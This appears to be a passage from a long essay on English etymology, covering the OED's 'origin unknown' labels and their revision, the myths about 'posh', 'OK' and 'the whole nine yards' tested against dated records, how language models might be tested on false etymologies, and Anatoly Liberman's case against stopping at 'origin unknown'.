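Other etymologists are more confident about "ocean". Merriam-Webster's *Ocean* entry calls the Greek word "probably of pre-Greek substratal origin", meaning that Greek speakers took it from a language spoken in the region before theirs. The main evidence is that the word has variant Greek forms, such as *Ōgēn* and *Ōgenos*. The editors think this variation strongly suggests a non-Indo-European source, and they reject an old comparison with Sanskrit as unconvincing. The etymologist Robert Beekes also classes the word as pre-Greek.

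The OED's editors evidently require more evidence. Ktschwarz found only eight entries in which they suggested a pre-Greek origin, each time with "perhaps". "Ocean" can therefore have an "unknown" origin in one good dictionary and a "probable" one in another, so a question-writer looking for words whose origins are unknown to the field couldn't just copy the label from a single dictionary.

The OED doesn't appear to publish a rule for choosing between "unknown", "uncertain" and "obscure", so readers must infer the differences from the entries. Ktschwarz guesses that "unknown" means the editors can't even tell whether Greek speakers borrowed the word. For many other Greek words, including the sources of "abacus" and "angel", the editors write that the word was "perhaps" or "probably" borrowed.

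The editors can sometimes say more about the missing source. In the entry for "mint", the plant, they describe Latin *menta* and Greek *minthē* as probably both borrowed "from an unidentified source". "Plumb" goes back to Latin *plumbum*, "lead", which they think came from the same source as the Greek word for the metal. They suggest that this source was an Iberian language, because the Greeks and Romans first got their lead from Spain.

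A judgement about a word's origin can take a long time to reach the dictionary. The revised entry for "vaccinium", a group of plants that includes blueberries, treats the Latin word and Greek *hyakinthos*, "hyacinth", as separate loans from a language outside Indo-European. Ktschwarz points out that the linguist Antoine Meillet had argued in 1908, more than a century earlier, that the two words were borrowed in parallel.

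A word's oldest origin can be more certain than its later history. In the Oxford English Dictionary's *Updates to the OED* (2022), Durkin explains that French speakers borrowed the word that became English "coach" "probably from either Italian or German". Its ultimate source, however, is securely identified as Kocs, a Hungarian town where craftsmen built such vehicles. An editor who stopped at the first uncertain step would have left out the best-established part of the etymology.

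Sometimes only part of a word's origin is uncertain, also. "Chiollagh", a word for a wide open fireplace on the Isle of Man, comes from Manx. Isle of Man Today's *Three Manx words added to the Oxford English Dictionary in latest update* reports that the dictionary traces the Manx word to an Early Irish one made up of *teine*, "fire", and "an element of uncertain origin".

Research can add a great deal to an entry without finding the word's origin. In its entry for "muzzy", the first edition mentioned a similarity to "mossy" and pointed readers to "mosy", which it defined only as "downy". The revisers went back to dialect dictionaries and found that people had also used "mosy" to describe decayed fruit, confused or drunken people and hazy weather. These senses are much closer to "muzzy", and Durkin thinks the two words are probably related. He even suggests how the vowel may have changed.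 But he can't say where the words came from, so his draft of the revised entry begins "Etymology obscure".

### Provisional revisions and their dates

For about twenty years, the revisers generally finished every part of an entry before publishing it. A mistaken etymology could therefore stay online until they had also revised the definitions and quotations. An announcement reproduced in Languagehat's *OED Milestones* calls the resulting website a "hybrid text" of fully revised and wholly unrevised entries. The editors decided to also revise the most urgent parts of entries separately.

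According to a December 2020 post that languagehat quotes, the OED's etymologists had used spare time over eighteen months to revise more than 1,500 etymologies and their lists of spellings. They chose entries that had no etymology or one they knew they could improve. The OED added a dated note to each entry's history that reads "Etymology and variant forms provisionally revised".

It is sensible to treat an etymology as provisional if it is revised before the full search for new quotations, because it may have to change again when the search is complete. As Durkin recounts, Murray told the Philological Society in 1884 that choosing between two plausible etymologies may depend on the forms and meanings a word has had in English.

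Many of these entries had never had an etymology. The Oxford English Dictionary's update notes for June and September 2021 each record more than 450 first etymologies, including those for "budgie", "groundhog" and Batman's "Gotham". A missing etymology in the older dictionary could therefore simply mean that nobody had written one. Revising one word can also require revising another. The editors updated "cabin" in September 2022 along with "cabinet", because "cabinet" may be an English formation from "cabin" or may owe more to French *cabinet*.

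Revision of the whole dictionary has been slow. Examining the OED's *OED3*, a page on an independent Oxford website, records that the editors finished everything from M to R between 2000 and 2010, then stopped working through the alphabet in order. They also stopped publishing full lists of revised entries. The Life of Words' *OED3 Revision, Revised for 2020* estimates that new or revised entries rose from 50.4% of the dictionary at the end of 2018 to 52% in December 2019. At that rate, the remaining 48% would take another thirty years. New or revised entries made up a larger share of the text, 67% in 2018, because revised entries tend to be twice as long as the ones they replace.

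*Examining the OED* still used the 52% figure in June 2025. More recent announcements from Oxford University Press instead count the work done each quarter. *10 highlights from the March 2026 Oxford English Dictionary update* (2026) reports over 950 revised senses and over 500 new items. *What's new in the Oxford English Dictionary?* (2026) reports more than 900 additions for June, in a dictionary of over 500,000 entries. The share of etymologies revised can't be calculated from these counts, because one entry may have dozens of senses but only one etymology.

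Some errors have therefore stayed in the dictionary long after researchers found them. A commenter on languagehat noted that the entry for "Hoosier", a person from Indiana, still gave a letter dated 1826 as its first evidence. The letter mentions Holt County, Missouri, which didn't exist until 1841, and its real date is 1846. Correctly dated, it would no longer be the earliest example in the entry.

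The date displayed on an entry doesn't always show what was revised. The Life of Words' *OED “Transgender” Update Update* criticizes an entry that had one date for its latest full update and a later one for its "latest version published online". Readers couldn't tell whether the changes in between were to the punctuation, the etymology or something else. The post calls for a separate revision history for each part of an entry. The notes on provisional etymologies partly meet this need, because they name the part that the editors revised.

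Even unrevised entries differ from the old text. *Continuous change*, from Examining the OED, explains that the editors removed a symbol that had marked some uses as erroneous. They also redated quotations from every Shakespeare text whose earliest source is the First Folio of 1623, which can change who appears to have used a word first. A "previous version" link led to the 1989 text, so readers could compare the two.

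Dated versions would also help in testing language models. If a model gave a Germanic origin for "morel", a tester with only the revised entry would mark the answer wrong and might conclude that the model had made it up. The older entry would show that the model could have learned the theory from a respectable dictionary. For "ocean", the answer "from Greek" would match the older entry, but a tester with the revised entry could also test whether the model could report that the OED's editors consider the Greek word's origin unknown.

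## Posh, OK and the whole nine yards: popular origin stories tested against dated records

Merriam-Webster's editors get dozens of letters a year from readers who are sure they know where "posh" comes from. The publisher answers them on a help page, *Doesn't the Word "posh" come from "port out, starboard home"?*

In the popular story, "posh" comes from "port out, starboard home", the cabins rich passengers booked on Peninsular and Oriental Steam Navigation Company (P&O) ships between England and India. On the way out, port cabins got the morning sun and then had the rest of the day to cool, while starboard cabins were still hot at bedtime. On the way home, the sides were reversed. The company supposedly stamped P.O.S.H. on these passengers' tickets.

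Word researchers have checked the popular story about "posh" and the many stories about "OK" and "the whole nine yards" against dated records. Only "OK" now has an origin that most scholars accept.

### The tickets nobody has found

The earliest certain use of "posh" to mean "stylish" is in E. Charles Vivian's *The British Army from Within* (1914), which reports that cavalrymen liked to wear "posh" clothing, meaning better clothes than the army issued. Neither this use nor a possible earlier one has anything to do with ships. The Wordorigins article *posh* (2022) gives the earlier one, from a P. G. Wodehouse story in which a schoolboy praises his waistcoat. The waistcoat is "stylish" in the 1901 magazine version, "push" in a 1903 edition and "posh" in later editions. "Push" may be a misspelling of "posh", but nobody can be sure.

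The story about ships appears later than the word. For years, the earliest known version was a letter in the *Times Literary Supplement* of October 1935. In 2011 Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, found the story in a *Times of India* children's column from April 1933. Taylor-Blake (2022), in *Earlier Instance of Etymological Myth for "Posh"*, then traced it to the London *News Chronicle* of 5 August 1932, where a columnist had heard it from a barrister about to sail for India. O'Toole (2023) showed in *Earliest Known Occurrence of Etymythology of "Posh"* that a Lahore newspaper repeated the barrister's explanation fifteen days later. The earliest known records of the word and the story are therefore eighteen years apart. The gap was seventeen years when the earliest known dates were 1918 and 1935, so new finds have moved both dates back without narrowing it.

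These early versions don't mention tickets. According to the 1932 column, P&O travellers coined the word themselves. In February 1933 a Staffordshire newspaper described "port out, starboard home" as a saying among travellers and called it only "probable" that the slang word came from its initials. The stamped ticket seems to be a later addition, and it gave researchers something to look for.

In 1962 P&O's librarian couldn't find any evidence that the company had stamped "POSH" on anything, although P&O used the "port out, starboard home" story in its advertising that decade. George Chowdharay-Best, later a researcher for the OED, published an article on the question in 1971. His most damaging finding, reported in *Posh*, a column in *The Spectator* (Wordsworth, 2019), was that P&O didn't issue return tickets in the period when the word supposedly arose. He also studied plans of the company's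 ships and found that the first, the *Hindostan*, had central cabins with corridors to port and starboard, so its passengers had less reason to care which side they were on.

A few people have said they saw a ticket marked P.O.S.H. The most detailed account in Merriam-Webster's files is from a retired mariner, who remembered violet letters on a round-trip ticket in 1913. Its owner was a European official returning to Hong Kong, where he had booked the trip. His outward voyage had therefore been towards Europe, so the cooler cabins would have been starboard out and port home, and the ticket should have read S.O.P.H. The mariner may have seen some other stamp and remembered it differently after hearing the story. Michael Quinion writes in World Wide Words' *Posh* that no dictionary editor will accept such memories until a ticket turns up.

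The missing tickets don't disprove the 1932 version, in which the phrase was only a saying. But researchers have found no example of the saying from before 1932, and "posh" first appears as army slang. Grammarphobia (2011) adds that acronyms were rare before the 1930s, and Liberman calls the acronym theory "compromised beyond redemption".

Etymologists disagree about where "posh" came from. It was already slang for money in 1830, when a witness at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, explained the word. This "posh" probably comes from a Romani word for "half", as in "halfpenny". By 1890 "posh" could also mean a dandy. The American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *posh* derives the adjective "probably" from this older slang. The OED's editors are more cautious. They call it "possible" that the adjective came from the money sense, the dandy sense or both, in notes quoted in *Earlier Instance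 of Etymological Myth for "Posh"* (Steinbok, 2011). They also mention Urdu *safed-pōś*, "dressed in white" and so "well-dressed", but object that the sounds are a problem and that there is no direct evidence of how the word reached English.

The Wordorigins article favours the Urdu word, partly because British soldiers served in India and "posh" was army slang by 1914. Merriam-Webster's *Posh* gives only "origin unknown". A reader who looks up "posh" in three good dictionaries can therefore find "probably", "possible" and "unknown", but no support for the ticket story.

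### OK in the Boston newspapers

People have traced "OK" to Greek *ola kala*, "all good", Finnish *oikea*, "correct", and the Scots *och aye*. Others have traced it to Aux Cayes, a Haitian port known for its rum, to the telegraphers' phrase "open key", and to Orrin Kendall, whose biscuits fed the Union army in the American Civil War. Quinion, in World Wide Words' *OK*, points out that accidental resemblances between languages are surprisingly common. Anyone who looks through enough languages will find a match for a word this short.

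Allen Walker Read, a professor of English at Columbia University, found the evidence for the origin of "OK" that most scholars now accept. According to the obituary *Allen Walker Read, 96; Word Scholar Traced Origin of 'OK'* in the *Los Angeles Times*, he began in 1941 by looking for an earlier example of the word to help friends at the *Dictionary of American English*. The article he published that year traced it to the 1840 presidential campaign. Martin Van Buren, who was running for re-election, came from Kinderhook, New York, and was nicknamed "Old Kinderhook", and his supporters formed O.K. Clubs.

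Read later found older examples of "OK." Wishydig (2007) explains that Read wrote his first 1963 article in *American Speech* mainly to show that his earlier account had started the history too late. Without the older examples, "Old Kinderhook" would have looked like a good etymology, because it explains both letters and the clubs are well documented.

Read's new evidence came from Boston, where newspaper editors had taken up joke abbreviations in the summer of 1838. *OK / okay / A-OK* (2021), another Wordorigins article, reproduces many of them. In June 1838 the *Boston Morning Post* reported that a duelist "F.A.H." ("fell at Hoboken") and that the consequences "R.T.B.S." ("remains to be seen"). Some of the jokes depended on bad spelling. A New York newspaper explained in July 1839 that "K.G." meant "no go" and "K.Y." meant "no use".

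Read also found a close forerunner of "OK" in the *Post* of 18 June 1838: "O.W.", for "all right" as if spelled "oll wright" (quoted in *More on early txtng*). On 23 March 1839 the same newspaper printed "o.k.—all correct" in a joking reply to an editor in Providence, and it used "O.K." again on 10 April with the same explanation. In December its editor, Charles Gordon Greene, wrote that a contributor's letters were "all 'O.K.'" Expanded, this would mean "all all correct", so he had evidently begun to treat "O.K." as a word in its own right.

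The earliest known example of "OK" was printed with an explanation of the letters. The newspaper that printed it had already made the same kind of joke, with the same misspelling of "all". Other newspapers picked it up quickly. *Early use of "O.K.=all correct"* (Shapiro, 2013) discusses an example from Baltimore dated 15 April 1839 and mentions one from Salem dated 12 April. The 1840 presidential campaign then made "OK" famous across the country, which is probably why it outlived most of the other abbreviations.

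The campaign also produced a false etymology. Van Buren's opponents spread the story that Andrew Jackson, the previous president, was illiterate and had written "O.K." for "all correct". Later readers thought a Tennessee court record from 1790 proved the story because they misread "O.R.", a clerk's abbreviation for "order recorded", as "O.K."

Another theory involving Jackson is that he picked up the Choctaw word *oke*, roughly "is it so?", and made it popular. W. S. Wyman, an English professor, suggested this in 1885 but wasn't certain, and wrote that the story was at least *ben trovato*, or well invented. The folk singer Pete Seeger was still spreading the theory in the 1960s, according to NPR's *OK, is Martin Van Buren responsible for the tiny word that punches* (2025).

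Read's account has one gap, which is that Lighter (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *OK history*, reports finding no example of "oll korrect" from before the 1839 "OK". The misspelled phrase is therefore an inference from the abbreviation and from parallels such as "oll wright". A few people reject the whole account. In the same discussion, ZS objected that NPR had left out a 1784 citation from Black American speech. An example that early would be important if it were the same word, but supporters of this theory would have to explain why the word then disappears from the record for 55 years and why the Boston editors spelled it out as "all correct". Shapiro, who has searched newspaper databases for an older "OK" since they became available, had not found one by 2013.

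### Nine yards, six yards and no known object

In 1982 the language columnist William Safire called the origin of "the whole nine yards" "one of the great etymological mysteries of our time". He thought the phrase referred to the capacity of a cement truck. In KAZU's *'The Whole Nine Yards' Of What?* (2013), the linguist Geoff Nunberg lists other theories, including the ammunition belts of Second World War fighter planes, the cloth in a royal bridal train, and the yards, or horizontal poles, that held the sails on a three-masted ship.

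When the earliest known examples dated from 1962, all of these stories were possible. Then Bonnie Taylor-Blake, a neuroscience researcher who also worked on the history of "posh", found the phrase in a Kentucky hunting and fishing magazine from 1956. In 2012 she found a South Carolina newspaper headline from 1921, "The Whole Six Yards of It", above a detailed account of a baseball game. In *You can quote them*, Shapiro describes then finding two examples from 1912 in a Kentucky newspaper, the *Mount Vernon Signal*. In one, the newspaper apologized for missing some news and promised "the whole six yards" in the next issue.

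These dates ruled out every origin story involving the Second World War. In *Front-Page New York Times Story on "The Whole Nine Yards"*, Shapiro also cites a statement that the inventor of the first truck mixer applied for a patent in 1916. If so, the cement truck was also invented too late to be the source of the phrase.

Shapiro explained the change from six to nine as "phrase inflation", in which the number in an expression grows over time. "Cloud nine", for example, was once "cloud seven". But researchers later found examples with nine that are older than any known example with six. The Wordorigins page *whole nine yards* (2025) quotes an Indiana newspaper that warned readers in May 1907 that it could not promise "the full nine yards" of a local baseball game. In June 1908 the same newspaper predicted that a man with a fishing story would find a listener and "give him the whole nine yards".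 A contributor to a message-board thread, *"Whole Nine Yards," Revisited. Again*, lists a Kentucky example from three weeks earlier.

A handful of small-town newspapers show that the number in the phrase wasn't fixed, which weakens any origin story that depends on exactly nine yards of something. We can't tell from them which number speakers used first.

The best surviving theories involve cloth, since people were buying it by the yard long before 1907. In a humorous story that many newspapers printed in 1855, a tailor complains that a seamstress has "put the whole nine yards into one shirt!" The OED's editors cite this example, but the Wordorigins article argues that it is only a literal measurement. The next example of the full phrase came more than fifty years later. W. K. Kennedy had already used "nine yards" figuratively in an 1850 letter to a Missouri newspaper, where he dismissed his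 opponent's previous letter as "your last 'nine yards'". The shirt joke therefore can't be the origin of using "nine yards" for a long-winded piece of writing.

The article concludes that "yard" had come to mean a large but vague quantity, often of talk or writing, and that the phrase never referred to a particular object. This fits the early examples well, many of which are about telling a story or giving the news. Shapiro had also considered this explanation but left the question open. Blackburn (2025), in *Barf, Funk, Tug, and Other Etymological Mysteries*, still considers lengths of fabric a plausible source and calls the origin uncertain. It is hard to prove that no object was ever involved, because a single early letter explaining the phrase could show otherwise.

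### What each kind of evidence can rule out

The evidence against these stories varies a lot in strength:

| Story | Main evidence against it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "OK" from Orrin Kendall's army biscuits | "OK" was in print in 1839, and the Civil War began in 1861 | Decisive |
| "Nine yards" from wartime ammunition belts | The phrase was in print by 1908 | Decisive |
| "Posh" from stamped tickets | No ticket or company record has turned up, and P&O issued no return tickets at the time | Strong |
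| "OK" from Choctaw *oke* | The earliest examples explain the letters as "all correct" | Strong |
| "Nine yards" from a length of cloth | Many early examples are about talk or writing | Weak |

The best evidence against an origin story is a record of the word from before the story could have happened, because one securely dated example is enough to disprove it. Such a record also rules out a story Blackburn mentions, that "marmalade" comes from *Marie est malade*, "Mary is ill", which a maid whispered to the seasick Mary, Queen of Scots. The OED's editors have an English example of "marmalade" from 1480, and Mary was born in 1542.

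It is less damaging for an explanation to appear long after the word, as long as it rests on documents from the right time. Read's account of "OK" came 124 years after the first example but drew on such documents. The "posh" story also appeared long after the word, and it has no documents from the time to support it.

The lack of a record is stronger evidence when researchers have searched where the record would probably be. A search of P&O's records is a good test of a story about P&O's tickets. The absence of "the whole nine yards" from other newspapers before 1907 is weaker evidence, because people can say a folksy phrase for decades before anyone prints it.

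An etymologist also has to ask whether people formed words in the proposed way at the time. This test counts against the acronym story for "posh", but a general rule against old acronyms could have led a careless editor to reject the true origin of "OK". NPR's article distinguishes an acronym, which people pronounce as a word, from an initialism, which they pronounce letter by letter. "OK" began as an initialism in Boston, where editors were printing new ones for fun. Evidence about Boston in 1838 is therefore more useful here than a rule about the whole nineteenth century.

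Each of these tests can rule out an origin story without a better one to replace it. The ammunition story would still be wrong if nobody ever found out why people said "nine yards", just as the proposed link between "care" and Latin *cura* would fail even if no other origin were known.

### Why people like these stories

According to Merriam-Webster's guide to word histories, "No origin is more pleasing to the general reader than an acronymic one." An acronymic origin explains every letter of the word, and anyone can follow it without knowing Romani or the history of English sounds.

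In *The functional view of intuitive etymological explanations*, a Cognitive Science Society conference paper, Sommer and Floyd (2025) suggest that such stories also help people learn words. A story connects an unfamiliar word to familiar ones, which gives the learner a reason for the word's form. A child might decide, for example, that coffee is called that because it makes people cough.

They tested this with 30 uncommon words. In the first experiment, 30 adults invented origin stories for some of the words and example sentences for the others. When later given the definitions, they supplied the right word 46% of the time for words with stories and 32% for words with sentences. Another 30 adults read false etymologies or example sentences that the researchers had taken from reference books and edited. They scored 47% for words with etymologies and 41% for words with sentences, a difference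 on the edge of statistical significance.

The second experiment compared false etymologies with true ones, using 28 of the words and 60 new participants. The researchers matched the two kinds for length and for how many words they shared with the definition. Participants supplied the right word 38% of the time after a false etymology and 32% after a true one. On an easier test, in which they chose a word to complete a sentence, they scored 47% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

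So the advantage was small and appeared on one test. The experiment also measured memory within a single session, and didn't test whether people believed the stories or would repeat them. The false etymologies came from a published collection of popular ones, so they may have been unusually memorable. Still, a story that helps people remember a word is more likely to be retold, whether or not it is true.

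The wording of a phrase can also lead people to make up a story about its origin. Nunberg thinks this happens with "nine yards" because the phrase is so specific but doesn't name a material. He used a phrase of his own, "the whole kazonga", only because he liked the sound. When he looked it up, he found an Italian adult comic book and a Zambian minister with the same name. He predicts that if the phrase caught on, somebody would say it came from one of them.

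### Leaving a false story out or printing it with a rejection

Merriam-Webster's editors leave the ticket story out of their entry for "posh". Israel's *posh* quotes the tenth edition of their *Collegiate Dictionary*, where they explain that they omit it "not because the story is unknown to us" but because nobody has produced evidence for it. The omission follows their rule for writing "origin unknown".

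But a reader who already believes the story finds nothing in the entry to contradict it. The publisher therefore answers such readers on its help page and in a 2016 article, *Does 'Posh' Really Come From Ocean Travel?*, which ends by inviting anyone who finds a stamped ticket to get in touch.

The American Heritage Dictionary's editors reject the ticket story in the entry itself. They give only the Romani derivation in the etymology, but in a separate note they tell the story, state that no known evidence supports it, and set out the evidence for the older slang word. The OED's editors also mention the story and refer readers to Chowdharay-Best's article.

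For a well-known story, the American Heritage approach seems better, because readers can see that the editors considered it and why they rejected it. It would make less sense for an obscure story, since the note might introduce the story to more people than it corrected. Editors also have to keep these notes up to date. Merriam-Webster's help page still dates "posh" to 1918 and the story to 1935, although the publisher's own entry dates the word to 1914. The argument still holds with the earlier date, but a reader who found the 1914 example might wonder what else on the page was out of date.

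### When a model has learned the story

The choice matters for language models because they learn from text people have written. A model trained on an entry that reads only "origin unknown" gets no direct evidence that the ticket story is wrong, as it would if the entry mentioned the story and rejected it.

Suppose that 70 out of every 100 passages on the origin of "posh" in a model's training text present the story as fact, and 30 reject it. If the model reproduced those proportions, it would give the story a probability of 70%. A system that answered whenever its confidence was above 60% would repeat the story. Raising the threshold to 80% would prevent that, but it would also block true answers in which the model had 70% confidence. It still wouldn't stop a myth that 90 out of 100 passages presented as fact. A threshold works when a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in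 its right ones, but a popular myth can make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

*TruthfulQA* tested early models in 2021 on 817 questions about common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. The questions and reference answers have also been public since then, and a newer model might do well simply because it has seen them. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test models on a large set of false etymologies.

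A few anecdotes describe how AI models answer questions about these origins. A contributor to the message-board thread on "the whole nine yards" reported that ChatGPT correctly answered that nobody knows, then listed the likeliest theories and their weaknesses. *How was POSH popularised in Chitty Bang?*, a thread on another forum, quotes a GPT model's answer about "posh". The model rejected the ticket story for lack of evidence, but added that the word is believed to have begun in the nineteenth century as upper-class slang for "elegant, stylish, or luxurious". This was also a mistake, because in the nineteenth-century records the word means money or a dandy, and the first certain example of the adjective is from the army in 1914.

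These are single answers from unidentified versions, but they suggest that the most famous myths may be poor test questions. Columnists, dictionary editors and hobbyists have rejected the "posh" story in print for decades, so a model may have seen the rejection as often as the story. A false etymology that nobody has refuted would be a harder test.

A good test would also include true stories that sound false. "OK" comes from a misspelled joke in a Boston newspaper, the kind of story sceptical readers learn to distrust. A model that had learned only to reject neat stories about initials would correctly reject the popular one about "posh" but would also reject the true one about "OK". Asking for the dates of the word's earliest example and of the earliest document that supports the story would help show whether the model's answer was based on evidence or only on a habit of rejecting such stories.

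## Anatoly Liberman's objection to stopping at "origin unknown"

In a letter read to members of the Philological Society in 1910, James Murray explained that when the OED called a word's etymology "uncertain" or "obscure", its editors had carefully discussed every suggested derivation, found none satisfactory and left them all out. Liberman (2008) quotes a report of the letter in *An Analytic Dictionary of English Etymology*. He thinks the policy was reasonable for the OED, which isn't mainly an etymological dictionary, but objects when etymological dictionaries do the same.

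Liberman's usual target is *The Oxford Dictionary of English Etymology* (1966), edited by C. T. Onions. For "awning", Onions gave the century the word appeared and the verdict "of unknown origin". For "eel", he listed three related words and reconstructed an older form, then gave the same verdict. Liberman asks why anyone would bother to write an etymological dictionary that can go no further. He calls the approach "all-or-none" because Onions printed the etymologies he trusted and didn't mention the proposals he had rejected.

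Like Merriam-Webster, other dictionaries use "origin unknown" even when scholars have proposed an origin. In Oxford University Press' *A Retrospective on “Origin Uncertain”*, Liberman writes that scholars have usually made many attempts to explain a word with this label. He wants dictionaries to replace the label with "a full-fledged discussion of the state of the art."

### From one word to a bibliography

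Liberman came to the subject by chance, as he recounts in *My Life in Etymology* (2014). He was reading about German dialects when he noticed that *Hitte*, a word for "goat", sounded like Heiðrún, the name of a goat in Norse myth. He wondered whether English "heifer", a young cow that hasn't yet calved, was related to them. Walter Skeat's etymological dictionary, which he had used for years, gave the origin of "heifer" as unknown. A friend then showed him an older dictionary by Hensleigh Wedgwood, which contained a tentative explanation. After half a year of reading, Liberman concluded that the three words were unrelated. He also realized that at this pace he could study only a few dozen more words in his lifetime.

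He needed a comprehensive bibliography of what scholars had written about English word origins, and none existed. He and his helpers began by going through Onions's dictionary and two other large ones, where they found about 1,500 obscure words worth discussing. Students and volunteers, including nurses, janitors and parking lot attendants, then spent about twenty years searching popular magazines while he read the scholarly journals. The bibliography came out in 2009. According to *Liberman and Levickij* (Stachowski, 2011), it lists more than 18,500 publications from 1692 to 1999.

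Liberman believes that some of these publications contain answers that dictionary editors had missed. Somebody had explained "slang" in a small provincial British journal at the end of the nineteenth century. A Swedish journal had published the origin of "cocktail", and two later scholars each announced the same explanation without knowing about the article. A reviewer of a French etymological dictionary proposed what Liberman calls a "truly excellent etymology" of "bigot", but later editions still gave the word's origin as unknown. If he is right about these words, the editors didn't know of origins that scholars had already published, and the label "origin unknown" misled anyone who took it to mean that no scholar had explained the word.

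### Liberman's method applied to "heifer"

"Heifer" first appears in Old English around 900. Its main form was *heahfore*, which looks like a compound of *heah* and *fore*. In his entry, Liberman gathers the proposals about each half and tests whether the halves make sense together.

The usual explanation of "heifer" is "high-stepper", from *heah*, "high", and *faran*, "to go". Liberman objects that this is an odd description of a young cow. It would also be a kenning, a riddling compound that Old English poets liked, and he doubts farmers would have used one for their cattle. Another scholar thought of calves' long legs and read the word as "high in front". But Old English speakers didn't form compounds from an adjective and an adverb of place.

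Skeat at first connected *-fore* with *fearr*, "bull", but later dropped the idea. Liberman can't see why anyone would use a word for a bull to name a cow that hasn't calved. Others have suggested "farrow", an adjective meaning "not in calf". The sounds fit, but the earliest record of "farrow" is from the fifteenth century, and Liberman doubts that farmers would have named a young cow for not being pregnant. Richard Hollick, commenting on Oxford University Press' *Still plowing with my heifer* (2021), replied that this distinction would matter a good deal to a dairy farmer. Even so, "not in calf" describes many older cows too, and "farrow" doesn't explain *heah*.

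In 1972 A. Brown argued that *heahfore* had never been a real word. Brown thought a scribe had made it up while translating a Latin word for a fattened animal, taking *heah* from Latin *altus*, "high", and *fore* from *ante*, "before". Liberman answers that farmers could hardly have picked up a scribe's invention and kept it in their dialects for twelve centuries. He also rejects a link with Old English *hæfer*, "goat", because the sounds don't correspond.

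Liberman builds on a proposal by Wedgwood. Some English dialects have the form *heckfore*, and *heck* can mean a fence or gate. Similarly, the Dutch word *hokkeling*, "heifer", comes from *hok*, "pen". Liberman therefore reconstructs an Old English *\*hægfore*, in which *hæg-* meant "enclosure". Later sound changes turned this into *heahfore*, so the resemblance to "high" is an accident. He takes *-fore* to be an old suffix that also occurs in the bird name "fieldfare". On this account, "heifer" originally meant "occupant of an enclosure", perhaps because farmers penned young cows to protect them from bulls.

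The first half of this etymology has better support than the second. The dialect form and the Dutch word both suggest a connection with pens, while the suffix occurs in only a few words, and the origin of "fieldfare" is itself unclear. Nobody has found *\*hægfore* in an Old English text. Liberman concedes that his translation is vague and that a firmer answer would require knowing more about cattle breeding in King Alfred's time. In 2021 he still called the solution only "fairly persuasive" and the word's origin debatable. An editor could agree with all his rejections, find the suffix doubtful and still print "origin unknown".

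### 538 words of unknown origin, or 84

Dictionaries disagree about which words to label "origin unknown". In 1981 Sterling Eisiminger published "Etymology Unknown: Toward a Master List of Words of Obscure Origin" in *American Speech*. He had written to the Merriam company and learned that its dictionary contained 538 words of unknown origin. When he checked them against about a dozen other dictionaries, including the OED, only 84 remained on the list. Shapiro (2026), in *most important unresolved English etymologies?*, still recommended the article to a colleague who had asked which etymological puzzles remained.

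At least one respectable dictionary apparently offered an etymology for the other 454 words, or 84% of the list. Merriam's editors may have known many of these etymologies and rejected them. The comparison also favours the least cautious dictionary, because a single guess was enough to remove a word from the list. And because it started from Merriam's words, it would have missed any that Merriam's editors explained but other editors considered unsolved. The figure of 538 depends on how much evidence one publisher required. The 84 are a better guide to where English etymologists were stuck in 1981, though later research may have solved some of them.

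There seems to be no reliable recent count of words of unknown origin in the OED. In September 2015, a search of its etymologies for "of unknown origin" found 815 entries. The first was "aal", which the dictionary traces to a Hindi name for the Indian mulberry tree, so only the Hindi word's origin is unknown. The search would also have missed entries with other wordings, such as the "Origin unknown" at "dog" or the revisers' "Etymology obscure". A useful count would have to separate words with no known source from words that can be traced to an earlier language but no further.

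### The case for a short label

Liberman's dictionary takes 231 pages to discuss 55 words. Stachowski calculates that at that rate, Onions's dictionary of about 24,000 entries would have needed roughly 101,000 pages. He praises Liberman for refusing to stop at "origin unknown", but he thinks the result is too complex for ordinary readers and will mainly inspire specialists.

Online dictionaries have plenty of room, but their editors still lack time. Liberman himself says it would be unrealistic to expect the editors of a general dictionary, for whom etymology is at most a twentieth of the work, to read dozens of articles on every difficult word. He also accepts that "no etymology is preferable to a wrong one." A guess gains authority from being in a dictionary, and other dictionaries may copy it. Liberman complains that most English etymological dictionaries do little more than recycle the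 OED, so the OED's editors have good reason to be careful about what they print. Mental Floss' *15 Basic Words That Are Etymological Mysteries* quotes him calling the ability to say "origin unknown" one of etymology's "bitter triumphs".

Some critics also doubt the answers Liberman prefers. He acknowledges that he often explains the hardest words as imitations of sounds or as sound-symbolic. His treatment of "girl" relies on a loose group of Germanic words that begin with *g*, contain *r* and refer to children, young animals or worthless things. One is Norwegian dialect *gorre*, which can mean a little boy or a lazy person. He thinks English speakers borrowed "girl" from Low German, which had a similar word. In his World Wide Words review of *An Analytic Dictionary of English Etymology*, Michael Quinion reports that some experts find such similarities inadequate. It is hard to be sure that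 speakers at the time associated these sounds with these meanings.

Philip Durkin made a related criticism in a 2009 review, which Considine quotes in *English Guides to Etymology from Skeat to Durkin* (2013). Liberman had placed "fuck" in a large group of loosely related verbs made up of *f*, a vowel and a stop consonant such as *k* or *t*. Durkin called this a "daring hypothesis" and complained that Liberman said very little about how the words were supposed to be related.

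Such theories are hard to test because the usual evidence doesn't apply to them. In his entry for "gawk", Liberman writes that imitative and expressive words "do not obey sound laws", that they pass easily between languages and that their age usually can't be determined. If he is right, a mismatched consonant or a date that doesn't fit can't rule out a proposed relative, and it isn't clear what could. His etymology of "heifer" is easier to test, since an early text with *\*hægfore* would confirm it and evidence about the suffix could count against it.

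His solution for "cockney" has been more widely accepted. Many dictionaries derived the word from "cock's egg", an expression for a small or misshapen egg. Liberman argues that Middle English had two words with the same spelling. One meant the egg, and the other meant a pet child, then a pampered person and finally a town-dweller. According to Quinion's review, some recent dictionaries have accepted this explanation, including the single-volume *Oxford Dictionary of English*.

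The most enthusiastic reviewer, the linguist John McWhorter, follows Liberman's derivation of "yet" in *A Shambling Magnificence*. Liberman traces the word to an early Germanic compound meaning roughly "there-towards". Its first consonant came from a similar adverb meaning "ever-towards", much as some people say "yourn" because they say "mine". McWhorter concludes that the words labelled "origin unknown" have recoverable histories, which goes further than Liberman does. Stachowski points out that some of Liberman's entries come close to "origin unknown" themselves. In the entry for "bird", for example, Liberman writes that "definitive conclusions cannot be expected".

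### Reporting the candidates without choosing one

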